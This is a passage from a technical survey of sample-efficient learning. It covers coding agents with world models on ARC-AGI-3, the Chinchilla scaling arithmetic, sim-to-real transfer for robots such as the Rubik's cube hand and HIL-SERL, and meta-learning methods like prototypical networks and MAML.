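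Sergey Rodionov built an agent with similar parts, and his results are a reason for more caution. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that the agent scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5. In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), he added the parts one at a time. The first version kept only a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a working program. The third was also prompted regularly to simplify the program, and the fourth also had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, with ready-made tools for checking.

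| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | + program | + simplification | + exact checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with exact checking always scored highest, sometimes by less than a point. It used roughly two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text-only version. A better language model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than any of the parts. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the text-only version completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than people.

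The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Rodionov's text-only agent could still write and run short scripts at any time, so the experiment tested the value of maintaining a program, not of using code. Schema's designers also chose the hardest games, where careful modelling helps most. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared four arrangements. The best was a compromise between the two approaches, in which the playing agent decided when to ask a separate builder for a model. It scored 88.49% with Claude Opus 4.8.

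Many of the differences are small, and Rodionov ran each version only once per game, as did Lehmann and colleagues. The games were also public before some of the models were released, so those models may have been trained on them. But Schema also helped on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. With Schema, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives, while the same model without Schema won 11 and lost 96.

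These low action counts are marginal ones, since pretraining had already taught the language models about objects, puzzles and programming.

### How far computation can replace samples

Imagined practice, search and replay all use extra computation to learn more from the same real steps. DreamerV3 is the clearest example. Enlarging its network from 12 million to 400 million weights, or increasing its replay ratio, reduced the number of real steps it needed to learn the two tasks tested.

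Learning a world model and practising inside it can take a lot of computation. On one GPU, reproducing DreamerV3 takes about four hours per Atari game, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. DIAMOND, whose world model generates full images, takes about 145 hours. From the same two hours of play, DIAMOND reaches a mean score of 146%, compared with 112% for DreamerV3.

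For language models, a formula gives an estimate of how far this exchange can go. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it in 2022, in the study that introduced the model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited weights and limited data.

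Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed amount of it, the best balance is the point where a slightly larger model and slightly less data would no longer reduce the loss. At that point,

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The model term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. If the model becomes infinitely large, its term disappears. The data term can then grow to fill the whole of that sum without changing the loss, so the number of tokens can fall to D′, where

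B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined the fit in 2024 and obtained α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which reduce the saving to about 7.1.

Most of the saving comes early, and each further gain costs much more computation:

| Model size | Data saving, original constants | Data saving, corrected constants | Computation, corrected constants |
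|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.9 times as much |
| 100 times larger | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold | 19 times as much |
| 1,000 times larger | 7.3-fold | 6.3-fold | 160 times as much |
| Infinite | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold | Infinite |

Patel uses this argument, rounding the figure to ten, to conclude that larger models alone cannot close the gap between language models and people, which is a factor of thousands or more. The conclusion holds for Chinchilla-style models. The argument also counts against the idea that people need less text only because the brain has more connections than a language model has weights.

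But the constants describe one kind of learner, a transformer (the standard language-model network) trained to predict text. A learner with a different architecture, training method or prior would have different constants and might not follow the formula at all, so the formula sets no limit for an Atari agent or a brain. It also gives average prediction loss, not the number of examples a model needs to learn a new skill.

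Even for language models, the limit applies only to enlarging the network. The formula does not cover other ways of using more computation on the same text, the simplest of which is to train on it again. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit fades.

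In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in the training text, trained a model to write one from the other, and added the new documents it wrote to the training data. Models with three and six billion weights learned more from this mixture than from repeating the original text. The method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much real text.

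Before training a language model on text, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained it to predict patterns on a grid, where each sequence followed a different, randomly chosen rule. After 160 million tokens of this, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from random weights. It also did better than a model that had begun with ten times as many tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The model had probably learned from the grids how to work out an unfamiliar rule from the examples in front of it.

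## Moving from simulation to physical robots

A physical robot gathers experience only in real time, wears out, can damage itself or its surroundings, and often needs a person to reset the scene after each attempt. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable walk typically takes tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous running on hardware.

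Robots can learn directly on hardware. In QT-Opt, an early large-scale project, robots learned to grasp objects from over 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). *SHOES* (2026), a study of legged robots, cites a demonstration in which a robot learned to walk in 20 minutes. But researchers who work on walking robots now nearly always train policies in simulation first. A simulated fall does no damage, thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and the program can put each one back on its feet instantly.

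The main obstacle is the reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the physical world that makes a policy work in simulation but fail on a physical robot.

### What simulators get wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes many causes of the gap between simulation and reality. One of the most important is contact. When a real finger presses on an object, both deform slightly. The finger may stick, slip or lose contact, and the friction changes with sliding speed. To save computation, simulators usually treat both as rigid and reduce the contact to a few points or a stiff spring. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with a robot hand, reports that simulators also simplify the shapes of surfaces. A grip that holds in simulation may therefore slip in reality.

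Motors also contribute to the gap between simulation and reality. A simulated motor usually delivers the commanded force at once, while a real one lags, has some slack in its gears, and may not respond to very small commands. The battery's voltage drops under load, so less force is available when the robot accelerates hardest. Manufacturers also build in filters and limits that researchers often cannot inspect.

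Sensor data also differs between simulation and reality. Simulated images may lack lens flare and distortion, and real depth cameras often fail on shiny or transparent surfaces. Simulators tend to add the same simple random noise everywhere, while real noise depends on temperature, lighting and the robot's movement.

Physical robots also face events that nobody modelled in simulation. Parts wear down, motors heat up, messages between computers get lost, and people walk past. A safety system that stops the arm at an invisible boundary may exist only on the real robot.

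Some problems would remain even if the simulator's physics were better. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that counts an insertion as successful because the part reached the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. The designer has to fix this by changing the definition of success. Training may also leave out objects or starting positions that the robot later encounters.

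Researchers can often correct a simulation's errors in a robot's dimensions, joint limits and calibration by modelling the robot more carefully. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), errors in simulated delays, friction and deformation are harder to remove, and a simulated movement can look right but be physically wrong.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose a robot earns a reward of between 0 and 1 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. Now suppose that on each step the simulator has a probability p of moving to the wrong next state. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far the simulator's estimate of a policy's value can be from the true value:

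error ≤ γp / (1 − γ)²

If p is 1%, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is almost useless.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that this limit is too pessimistic. The older proof adds a new 1% error on every step, even when the simulation has already gone wrong. The probability that it has made no error after t steps is at least 0.99ᵗ, and taking this into account gives:

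error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With the same numbers, the limit is 100 − 50.3 = 49.7, and a simple example reaches it exactly. In the simulator, a robot stands forever and receives a reward of 1 on every step, so its policy has a value of 100. The real robot has a 1% chance of falling on each step and cannot get up, so the same policy has a value of about 50.3.

| Chance of a wrong transition per step | Older limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
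|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

The policy that scores highest in a simulator can fall short of the best policy on the physical robot by up to twice the largest error in the simulator's scores, because the chosen policy's score may be too high and the best policy's score too low.

These are worst cases, because a walking robot measures its real position many times a second and can often correct a small error before it falls. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a simulator does not have to be exact, as long as the policy can tolerate the differences.

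### Fitting the simulator to the robot

OpenAI combined most of the remedies to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's policy and vision model entirely in simulation.

The researchers began with system identification, which means measuring the robot and adjusting the simulator to match. They sent the same series of commands to the real and simulated hands and recorded the joint positions. A real finger bent at the joint nearer the palm before it bent at the tip, while the simulated finger bent about equally at both. They added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger, then adjusted the simulator's settings until the two recordings matched as closely as possible.

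This cannot help much if the simulator's equations are wrong, for example because they treat a soft object as rigid. In that case, researchers can train a neural network on the differences between simulated and recorded movements and use it to correct the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a network that corrected the simulated aerodynamic forces on a fast-flying drone.

A learned model can also correct the commands. It learns which command makes the real robot move as the simulator predicts, so it can compensate for a motor that responds late or moves less than commanded. Either kind of model needs recordings of the real robot, but these only have to show how the robot moves, not how to do the task.

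### Training for a range of possible robots

Domain randomisation trains a policy on many variations of the simulator instead of relying on precise measurements of the robot. In each episode, the simulator draws properties such as friction, mass, motor strength and delay at random from a range. The policy has to work across the whole range, in the hope that the real robot falls within it.

Randomising appearance cut the cube-locating network's error in estimating the cube's orientation on real images from 129 degrees, about as bad as a random guess, to 7.8 degrees. Its error in simulation rose from 4 to 6.5 degrees.

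Varying simulated properties over wide ranges makes a task harder to learn, but narrow ranges may leave out the real robot. Akkaya and colleagues therefore automated the choice of ranges. Training starts with a single simulated hand based on measurements of the real one. The system regularly sets one property to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly.

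They compared automatic ranges with manually chosen ones on an easier task, in which the robot hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row. After about two weeks of training, both policies averaged just over 40 in simulation. On the real hand, the policy with manually chosen ranges averaged 2.7 and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. Longer training on more computers raised the automatic policy's average on the real hand to 32. A good score in simulation was poor evidence that a policy would work on the robot.

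The real robot also changed over time. An earlier OpenAI policy averaged 18.8 on the same task but scored only 4 when the researchers reran it after modifying the hand.

### Teachers with extra information

A simulator contains the exact position of every object and the friction of every surface, which a real robot cannot measure directly. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy first learns the task using this information. A student policy then learns to choose the same actions from the readings the real robot's sensors would provide. The student can practise in the simulator while the teacher supplies the action the teacher would have taken at each step, much as in on-policy distillation for language models.

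The Rubik's cube project used a related method. The network that estimated values received the exact state of the simulation because it was needed only during training, while the policy received noisy readings because it had to run on the real hand.

The project also used a teacher and student to save computation. Whenever the researchers wanted to change the design of the policy network, they trained the new network (the student) to copy the old one (the teacher). Starting again from random weights would have taken weeks or months of training.

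### Working out the robot's properties from its movements

A policy that treats all robots alike has to compromise, and may grip a light cube too hard so that it does not drop a heavy one. A policy with a memory can do better, because recent movements give it clues about the robot and the object. For example, if the cube turns less than expected after a push, it may be heavy or have stiff joints.

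The policy for the Rubik's cube had such a memory, and its weights did not change during a trial. To find out what the memory contained, the researchers trained a small separate network to predict the cube's properties from it. At the start of a trial, this network did no better than chance at telling whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Within ten seconds it was right more than 80% of the time. It was much less accurate about the cube's mass, which probably matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

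The policy also improved during a trial. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, the next flip was slower again. When they disabled one of the hand's joints, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, though the policy never fully made up for the missing joint.

### What the Rubik's cube hand could do

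The policy trained for several months on 64 GPUs and more than 29,000 processor cores. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, roughly 1,300 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake.

Ordinary software worked out the sequence of turns to solve the puzzle, and the hand only had to learn to carry them out. In the tests, the hand scrambled a solved cube, which is as hard for it as solving a scrambled one. A full scramble took 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, or 43 moves in total. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one move.

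The cube usually contained sensors that reported how far each face had turned. Each row of the table covers ten trials on the real hand.

| Training | How the system measured the faces | Average moves | Completed half the scramble | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
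| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate reflects only two successes, and it understates how well the hand handled each move. If every move were equally likely to fail, a 96% success rate per move would give about a 17% chance of completing all 43 moves (0.96⁴³ ≈ 0.17). The test was also close to the hardest possible, because it required 26 face turns and almost all scrambled cubes need fewer.

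The policy still made some progress when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied fingers together, although they did not measure how much. Keeping the hand working also took a lot of work. Changes to its tendon mechanism made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long.

### Humanoid walking in 15 minutes

Training in simulation has become routine for walking. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two humanoid robot models on one gaming GPU. They randomised mass, friction, motor settings and delays, added rough ground, and pushed the simulated robots every few seconds.

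The method runs thousands of simulated robots at once and reuses their stored experience, as DQN did. Its reward has fewer than ten parts, while earlier designs often had more than twenty. The robot earns most of its reward for moving at the commanded speed, and loses some for leaning, crossing its feet or moving jerkily. The researchers also used four GPUs to train one of the robots to copy human movements, including a dance lasting more than two minutes.

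The learning curves come from simulation, and the study demonstrates the policies on real robots but gives no success rate. The 15 minutes are elapsed time, not simulated experience. Fast training is useful because the first policy often fails on the real robot. Engineers then have to find the mismatch between simulator and robot, correct the simulator and train again, sometimes many times.

### Why walking came first

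Walking suits simulation well. The robot's body stays much the same from day to day, and in ordinary walking only its feet touch anything. Joint and tilt sensors supply most of the information the policy needs, so it can often do without cameras. The reward is easy to define, and the robot can correct a slightly bad step on the next one. Once the policy works, the robot can use it everywhere it goes.

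Flying has similar advantages because a drone normally touches only air. Aljalbout and colleagues note that drones trained with simulation have beaten human champions at racing.

Handling objects is harder than walking because each object has its own shape, weight and friction. The robot usually has to see the object, and cloth or cable changes shape as it moves. A one-millimetre error that makes no difference to a footstep can jam a plug. Researchers have still used simulation to train policies for assembly and two-armed tasks, and *Closing the Reality Gap* reports a policy for force-controlled grasping that ran on a physical robot hand without further training.

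A simulator learned from video might eventually model cloth and liquids better than hand-written physics. Dreamer 4 trained inside such a model of Minecraft, but a robot would need a model that also predicts forces accurately, and video does not show forces directly.

### Learning on the robot itself

Reinforcement learning on the real robot avoids the reality gap altogether, and it has become much faster. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL that learns most of its tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours. Training has three stages:

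1. A person steers the robot to collect examples of success and failure, which usually takes about five minutes. These train a classifier that looks at the camera images and gives a reward only when the task is complete.
2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck, the person takes over briefly with a hand-held controller, and does so less often as the robot improves.

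Half the data in each update comes from human demonstrations and corrections, and the other half comes from the robot's stored practice. The system starts with a vision network pretrained on ordinary photographs, so it does not have to learn to process images from scratch.

Demonstrations largely remove the search for a first reward, as with the lock of 20 switches. Practice then makes the policy faster and more reliable than imitation alone would. The table compares HIL-SERL with a policy trained only by imitation on a similar amount of human data.

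| Task | Robot training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable into a holder | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

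The average success rate across all 12 skills was 49.7% for imitation and 100% for HIL-SERL. Training took less than 24 hours in total, not counting the time spent on demonstrations.

These results are for narrow tasks. Each skill had its own policy, and for several skills the robot started with the part already in its gripper. To assemble a whole shelf, the researchers joined three policies with scripted movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this family of methods for learning each task as a single block and for not dealing explicitly with changes in what the cameras see.

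### Pretraining on human demonstrations

The rival approach is to train one large model on demonstrations of many tasks, then adapt it. The model is usually a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It normally starts from a model pretrained on images and text from the web.

A policy that only imitates people can at best match them. In *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined imitation with reinforcement learning. It first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. This is comparable to the time a teenager has spent awake, and far less than the 13,000 years of experience used to train the Rubik's cube hand.

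For each new task, the researchers then showed the model demonstrations and let it practise. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes stepped in to correct the robot. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. If an action brought success closer than expected, the system labelled it "positive", and otherwise "negative". The model trained on all the actions and their labels, so it could also learn from failed attempts. In use, its instructions included the label "positive", so it produced the better kind of action.

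The robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections. With the 200-second limit per attempt used in testing, a round would take at most about 17 robot-hours. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster.

A robot learned to assemble cardboard boxes in two rounds of 960 attempts each, with human help on 360 attempts per round. Attempts lasted up to ten minutes, so each round took up to 160 robot-hours. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second. The robot folded and labelled about 90% of the boxes within the time limit.

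The final models succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except folding varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. On that task, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of items folded per hour. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Most failures in the box task came from running out of time, and the robot still had trouble placing finished boxes on the stack. People had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

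### Practising only the hardest part

A robot can need much less practice if its model already does most of the task well. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a method that leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the movements the large model proposes. The small network receives a summary of the large model's internal state and stays close to the proposed movements unless it finds better ones.

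Training on Ethernet plug insertion took two hours, but the robot collected data for only 15 minutes of that time. Resets and other overhead took up the rest. The median attempt took 66 control steps after training, down from 228, compared with 146 for people controlling the robot. Half of the attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the data.

The method also improved screwdriving, fastening zip ties and plugging in a power cord, and made the most precise stages up to three times as fast. The large model could already pick up the tools and bring them into position, so this was not a test of learning from scratch.

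### How many demonstrations a new task takes

How much data a pretrained robot needs for a new task depends on how close the task is to its training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) reported a single model that matched the separately trained *π\*0.6* models on laundry, espresso and box tasks. The new model had learned partly from recordings of those models practicing, so its success does not show that practice is unnecessary.

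The model also folded T-shirts on a pair of large industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded about as often as expert operators did when they first tried the task on those arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours of experience controlling robots. However, both the model and the operators had already seen plenty of folding on a smaller robot.

The robot did less well when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. A search of the training data found only two of the company's own recordings involving an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the researchers trained the model to produce the instructions itself, and the robot could then do the task on its own without any new demonstrations of the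 movements.

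## Meta-learning: training on many tasks to learn a new one from few examples

Physical Intelligence trained a robot model on many tasks and then looked at how much data the next task took. Meta-learning directly trains a system to learn a new task from a few samples, by having it practise learning on many others.

A meta-learner has two loops. The inner loop learns one task, and the outer loop changes the learner so that the inner loop works better. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a collection of animal photographs with only ten of each kind of animal, too few to train an ordinary network from scratch. But telling cats from dogs takes much the same skills as telling cats from horses, such as finding the animal in the picture and recognising the shape of its ears. A meta-learner can pick up those skills by practising on many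 pairs of animals, then learn to tell a new pair apart from a handful of photographs.

### What the outer loop optimises

The outer loop looks for the learner that does best after adapting, averaged over the task distribution:

minimise over φ: E_T∼p(T) [ L( U(φ, S), Q ) ]

Here T is a task drawn from the task distribution p(T). S, the support set, is a small set of training examples from that task, and Q, the query set, is a separate set of test examples. φ is whatever the outer loop can change, such as a network's starting weights. U is the inner loop, which uses S to turn φ into a learner for this task, and L is that learner's loss on Q. The formula doesn't measure how well the learner does before it adapts, so a poor starting point isn't penalized if the learner improves quickly from there.

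Transfer learning means using what a system learned on one task to do better on another. It includes meta-learning and the more common method of pretraining a network and then fine-tuning it (continuing to train its weights on the new task). Multi-task learning trains one network on several tasks at once, usually because the designer wants it to do all of them.

| Approach | What the first stage of training optimises | What happens on a new task |
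|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | Performance on all the training tasks at once | The method has no built-in step for new tasks |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Performance on the pretraining data | Training continues on the new examples |
| Meta-learning | Performance on each training task after adapting to a few examples | The inner loop runs as it did in training |

Meta-learning reduces the marginal sample count at the price of a large total count.

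### The outer loop as a way to learn a prior

In Bayesian terms, the outer loop learns a prior and the inner loop updates it with evidence. Suppose each task is a coin, and the learner must predict the second toss after seeing the first land heads. If every coin is fair, the chance of another head is 50%. If the coins' biases are spread evenly between always tails and always heads, it is 67%. If half the coins have two heads and the other half have two tails, it is 100%.

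Now suppose a network trains on thousands of coins from one mint, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Its average loss is lowest when it makes exactly the right prediction for that mint, so it can learn to do this without being given a description of the mint.

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) applies this reading to neural networks. When the outer loop learns a network's starting weights, those weights are the prior. In a network with memory, the changing activity can track the evidence so far. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), meta-learning can produce a nearly optimal learner even where the exact Bayesian calculation is too hard to carry out.

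The Bayesian reading describes what an ideal meta-learner would do, but a real network may learn quickly for another reason. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) argues that networks mainly acquire useful mechanisms, such as a circuit that counts. The sequence ab, abab, ababab has a simpler rule than ab, aabb, aaabbb, but only the second requires a network to count. If so, the second should be the better training task, even though a prior for simplicity would favour the first.

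### A five-way, one-shot episode

The standard test of few-shot learning uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Twenty different people drew each character.

In a 5-way 1-shot task, the learner has to tell apart five new characters after seeing one drawing of each. The test program picks five characters that were not in the training set, labels them 1 to 5, and gives the learner one drawing of each as the support set. It then shows a different person's drawing of one of the five, and the learner has to give its label. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. Researchers call this an episode, although it doesn't involve actions or rewards as an episode in reinforcement learning does.

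Meta-training uses episodes of the same form with different characters. The labels change in each episode, so memorising that a certain character is number 3 doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to use the support set.

### Comparing new examples by distance

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used a network that turns each drawing into a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding. For each character, the method averages the embeddings of the support drawings to get a prototype. The probability that a query x belongs to character k then depends on its squared distance d from each prototype c:

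p(k | x) = exp(−d(x, c_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, c_j))

Suppose, for example, that the embedding has only two numbers, so each drawing is a point on a plane. The five support drawings are at (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) and (6, 1), and the query is at (1, 0). The squared distances from the query are 1, 4, 10, 13 and 26. The formula gives the first character a probability of about 95%, the second about 5%, and the other three almost zero.

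If the query is the first character, the loss is 0.05. If it is the second, the loss is 3.05, and the outer loop changes the network's weights to move drawings of the same character closer together. The inner loop only calculates averages and distances, so the method learns a new character without changing any weights.

Snell and colleagues found that it helped to train on harder tasks than those in the tests. Their Omniglot training episodes had 60 characters each, while the tests had 5 or 20. They suggest that choosing among more classes forces the network to make finer distinctions.

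### Learning where to start

Prototypical networks are designed for classification. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method, known as MAML, that works with almost any network trained by gradient descent, including one that learns by acting. The inner loop takes one or a few ordinary training steps on the new task, and the outer loop chooses the weights from which those steps begin:

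θ′ = θ − α ∇L_T(θ)

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_T L_T(θ′)

The first line is the inner loop, which moves the starting weights θ to the adapted weights θ′ for one task, with step size α. The second line is the outer loop, which changes θ, with step size β, to reduce the loss at the adapted weights, summed over a batch of tasks.

A network with a single weight shows how this differs from training on all the tasks together. Let the two tasks have the losses

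L₁(θ) = θ²/2 and L₂(θ) = 10(θ − 1)²/2

The best weight is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second. Joint training minimises the sum of the losses, so it settles at θ = 10/11, the solution of θ + 10(θ − 1) = 0. This is close to 1 because an error of the same size adds ten times as much loss on the second task.

With an inner step size of 0.1, one step on the first task takes θ to θ − 0.1θ = 0.9θ. One step on the second task takes θ to θ − 0.1 × 10(θ − 1) = 1, whatever its initial value. Since that step always solves the second task, the starting point MAML finds depends only on the first. The first task's loss after one step is (0.9θ)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0.

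| Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | First task after one step | Second task after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/11 (joint training) | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0 (MAML) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Before adaptation, MAML's starting point is 11 times worse than the joint solution, but one step from it solves either task. Starting from the joint solution, it would take 18 steps to bring the first task's loss below 0.01.

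The best starting point also depends on the inner loop. With a step size of 0.05, one step no longer solves the second task completely, and MAML would start at about 0.73.

Finn and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained networks to fit sine waves from a few points. Each task was a wave with its own height and horizontal shift. After MAML training, a network could fit a new wave from five points, even when they all lay in one half of the range, so it had learned that the curves repeat. A network trained on all the waves together and then fine-tuned on the same five points fitted the new wave badly, because its training data had paired the same input with different outputs.

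The outer update takes extra computation because it requires calculating how a change in θ affects θ′. Finn and colleagues tried skipping this calculation and using the gradient at the adapted weights. This made the network's computation about a third faster and barely changed its accuracy.

### Reading the examples as input

A network can also take the support set's labelled examples as input, followed by the query, and output an answer. Its weights stay fixed, so the inner loop consists entirely of changes in the network's activations. In-context learning in large language models is similar, although their developers did not necessarily train them for it.

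The table gives accuracy on new classes. MiniImageNet is a harder test that uses small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object. The last two rows compare a memory network, which reads the examples one after another, with a version of MAML. Neither has the convolutional layers that help a network process images.

| Method | Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
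|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 98.8% | 96.0% | 49.4% | 68.2% |
| MAML | 98.7% | 95.8% | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| MAML, no convolutions | 89.7% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Memory network, no convolutions | 82.8% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Prototypical networks and MAML performed almost equally well on Omniglot. They learned a new character from a single drawing, but only after training on 24,000 drawings of 1,200 other characters. The researchers rotated these drawings to make four times as many classes. On the photographs, both methods were wrong about half the time after seeing one example of each class.

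### MAML mostly reuses features

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether MAML makes a network better at learning, as the name "meta-learning" suggests. MAML's starting weights might let the whole network change quickly to suit a new task, or they might already compute features, such as shapes and textures, that suit almost any task in the distribution.

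The final layer, called the head, has to change for each new task, because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. To test whether the earlier layers also need to change, Raghu and colleagues froze them after MAML training and let only the head adapt. Accuracy on MiniImageNet fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. When they let every layer adapt, the outputs of the earlier layers hardly changed.

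They then restricted the inner loop to the head during training as well. This version did about as well as full MAML on images and on simple simulated movement tasks, and each training step was 1.7 times faster. They also tried removing the head after training and classifying each query by how closely its features matched those of the support examples, which scored 48.0% on the one-shot task. This method is very close to a prototypical network.

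The form of training still mattered a great deal. This table shows accuracy on MiniImageNet when the researchers kept the features from different kinds of training and used the same matching rule for all of them:

| How the features were trained | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| MAML with only the head adapting | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary classification of all the training classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
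| No training, random weights | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| All tasks together, with no adaptation | 26.5% | 34.2% |

The last method did worse than no training, probably for the same reason joint training failed on the sine waves. The network didn't have a separate output head for each task, so it had to give the same output for a dog in one task and an airplane in another.

On these benchmarks, most of the learning happens in the outer loop, and the inner loop does little more than attach labels to existing features. This supports the view that prior knowledge accounts for much of fast learning. The pattern may not hold for every task, since existing features are less useful when the new images look different from the training images. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites a variant of MAML that adapts the earlier layers and outperforms the original when the test images come from another dataset.

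### How quickly people learn new objects

If people learn new objects in this way too, a network with good fixed features and a simple learning rule should match them. Lee and DiCarlo (2022) tested this on 70 people and 1,932 models in *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*. They generated 128 unfamiliar three-dimensional objects and grouped them into 64 pairs. For each pair, people saw one object at a time for a fifth of a second, at a random size and angle against a random background. They pressed one of two keys to say which object it was, then found out whether they were right.

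People scored 65% on their second image, after feedback on only one. They reached 75% after about four images and 90% of their final performance after about six. By the hundredth image, they averaged 87%.

Each model took fixed features from one layer of a network already trained to classify photographs, then used feedback to adjust their weights with a simple learning rule. The researchers combined 276 layers with seven learning rules. All the models were less accurate than people over the first five images, but many had caught up or overtaken them by the last few. The best model averaged 88% over all 100 images, compared with 82% for people, although five individuals did better than the model.

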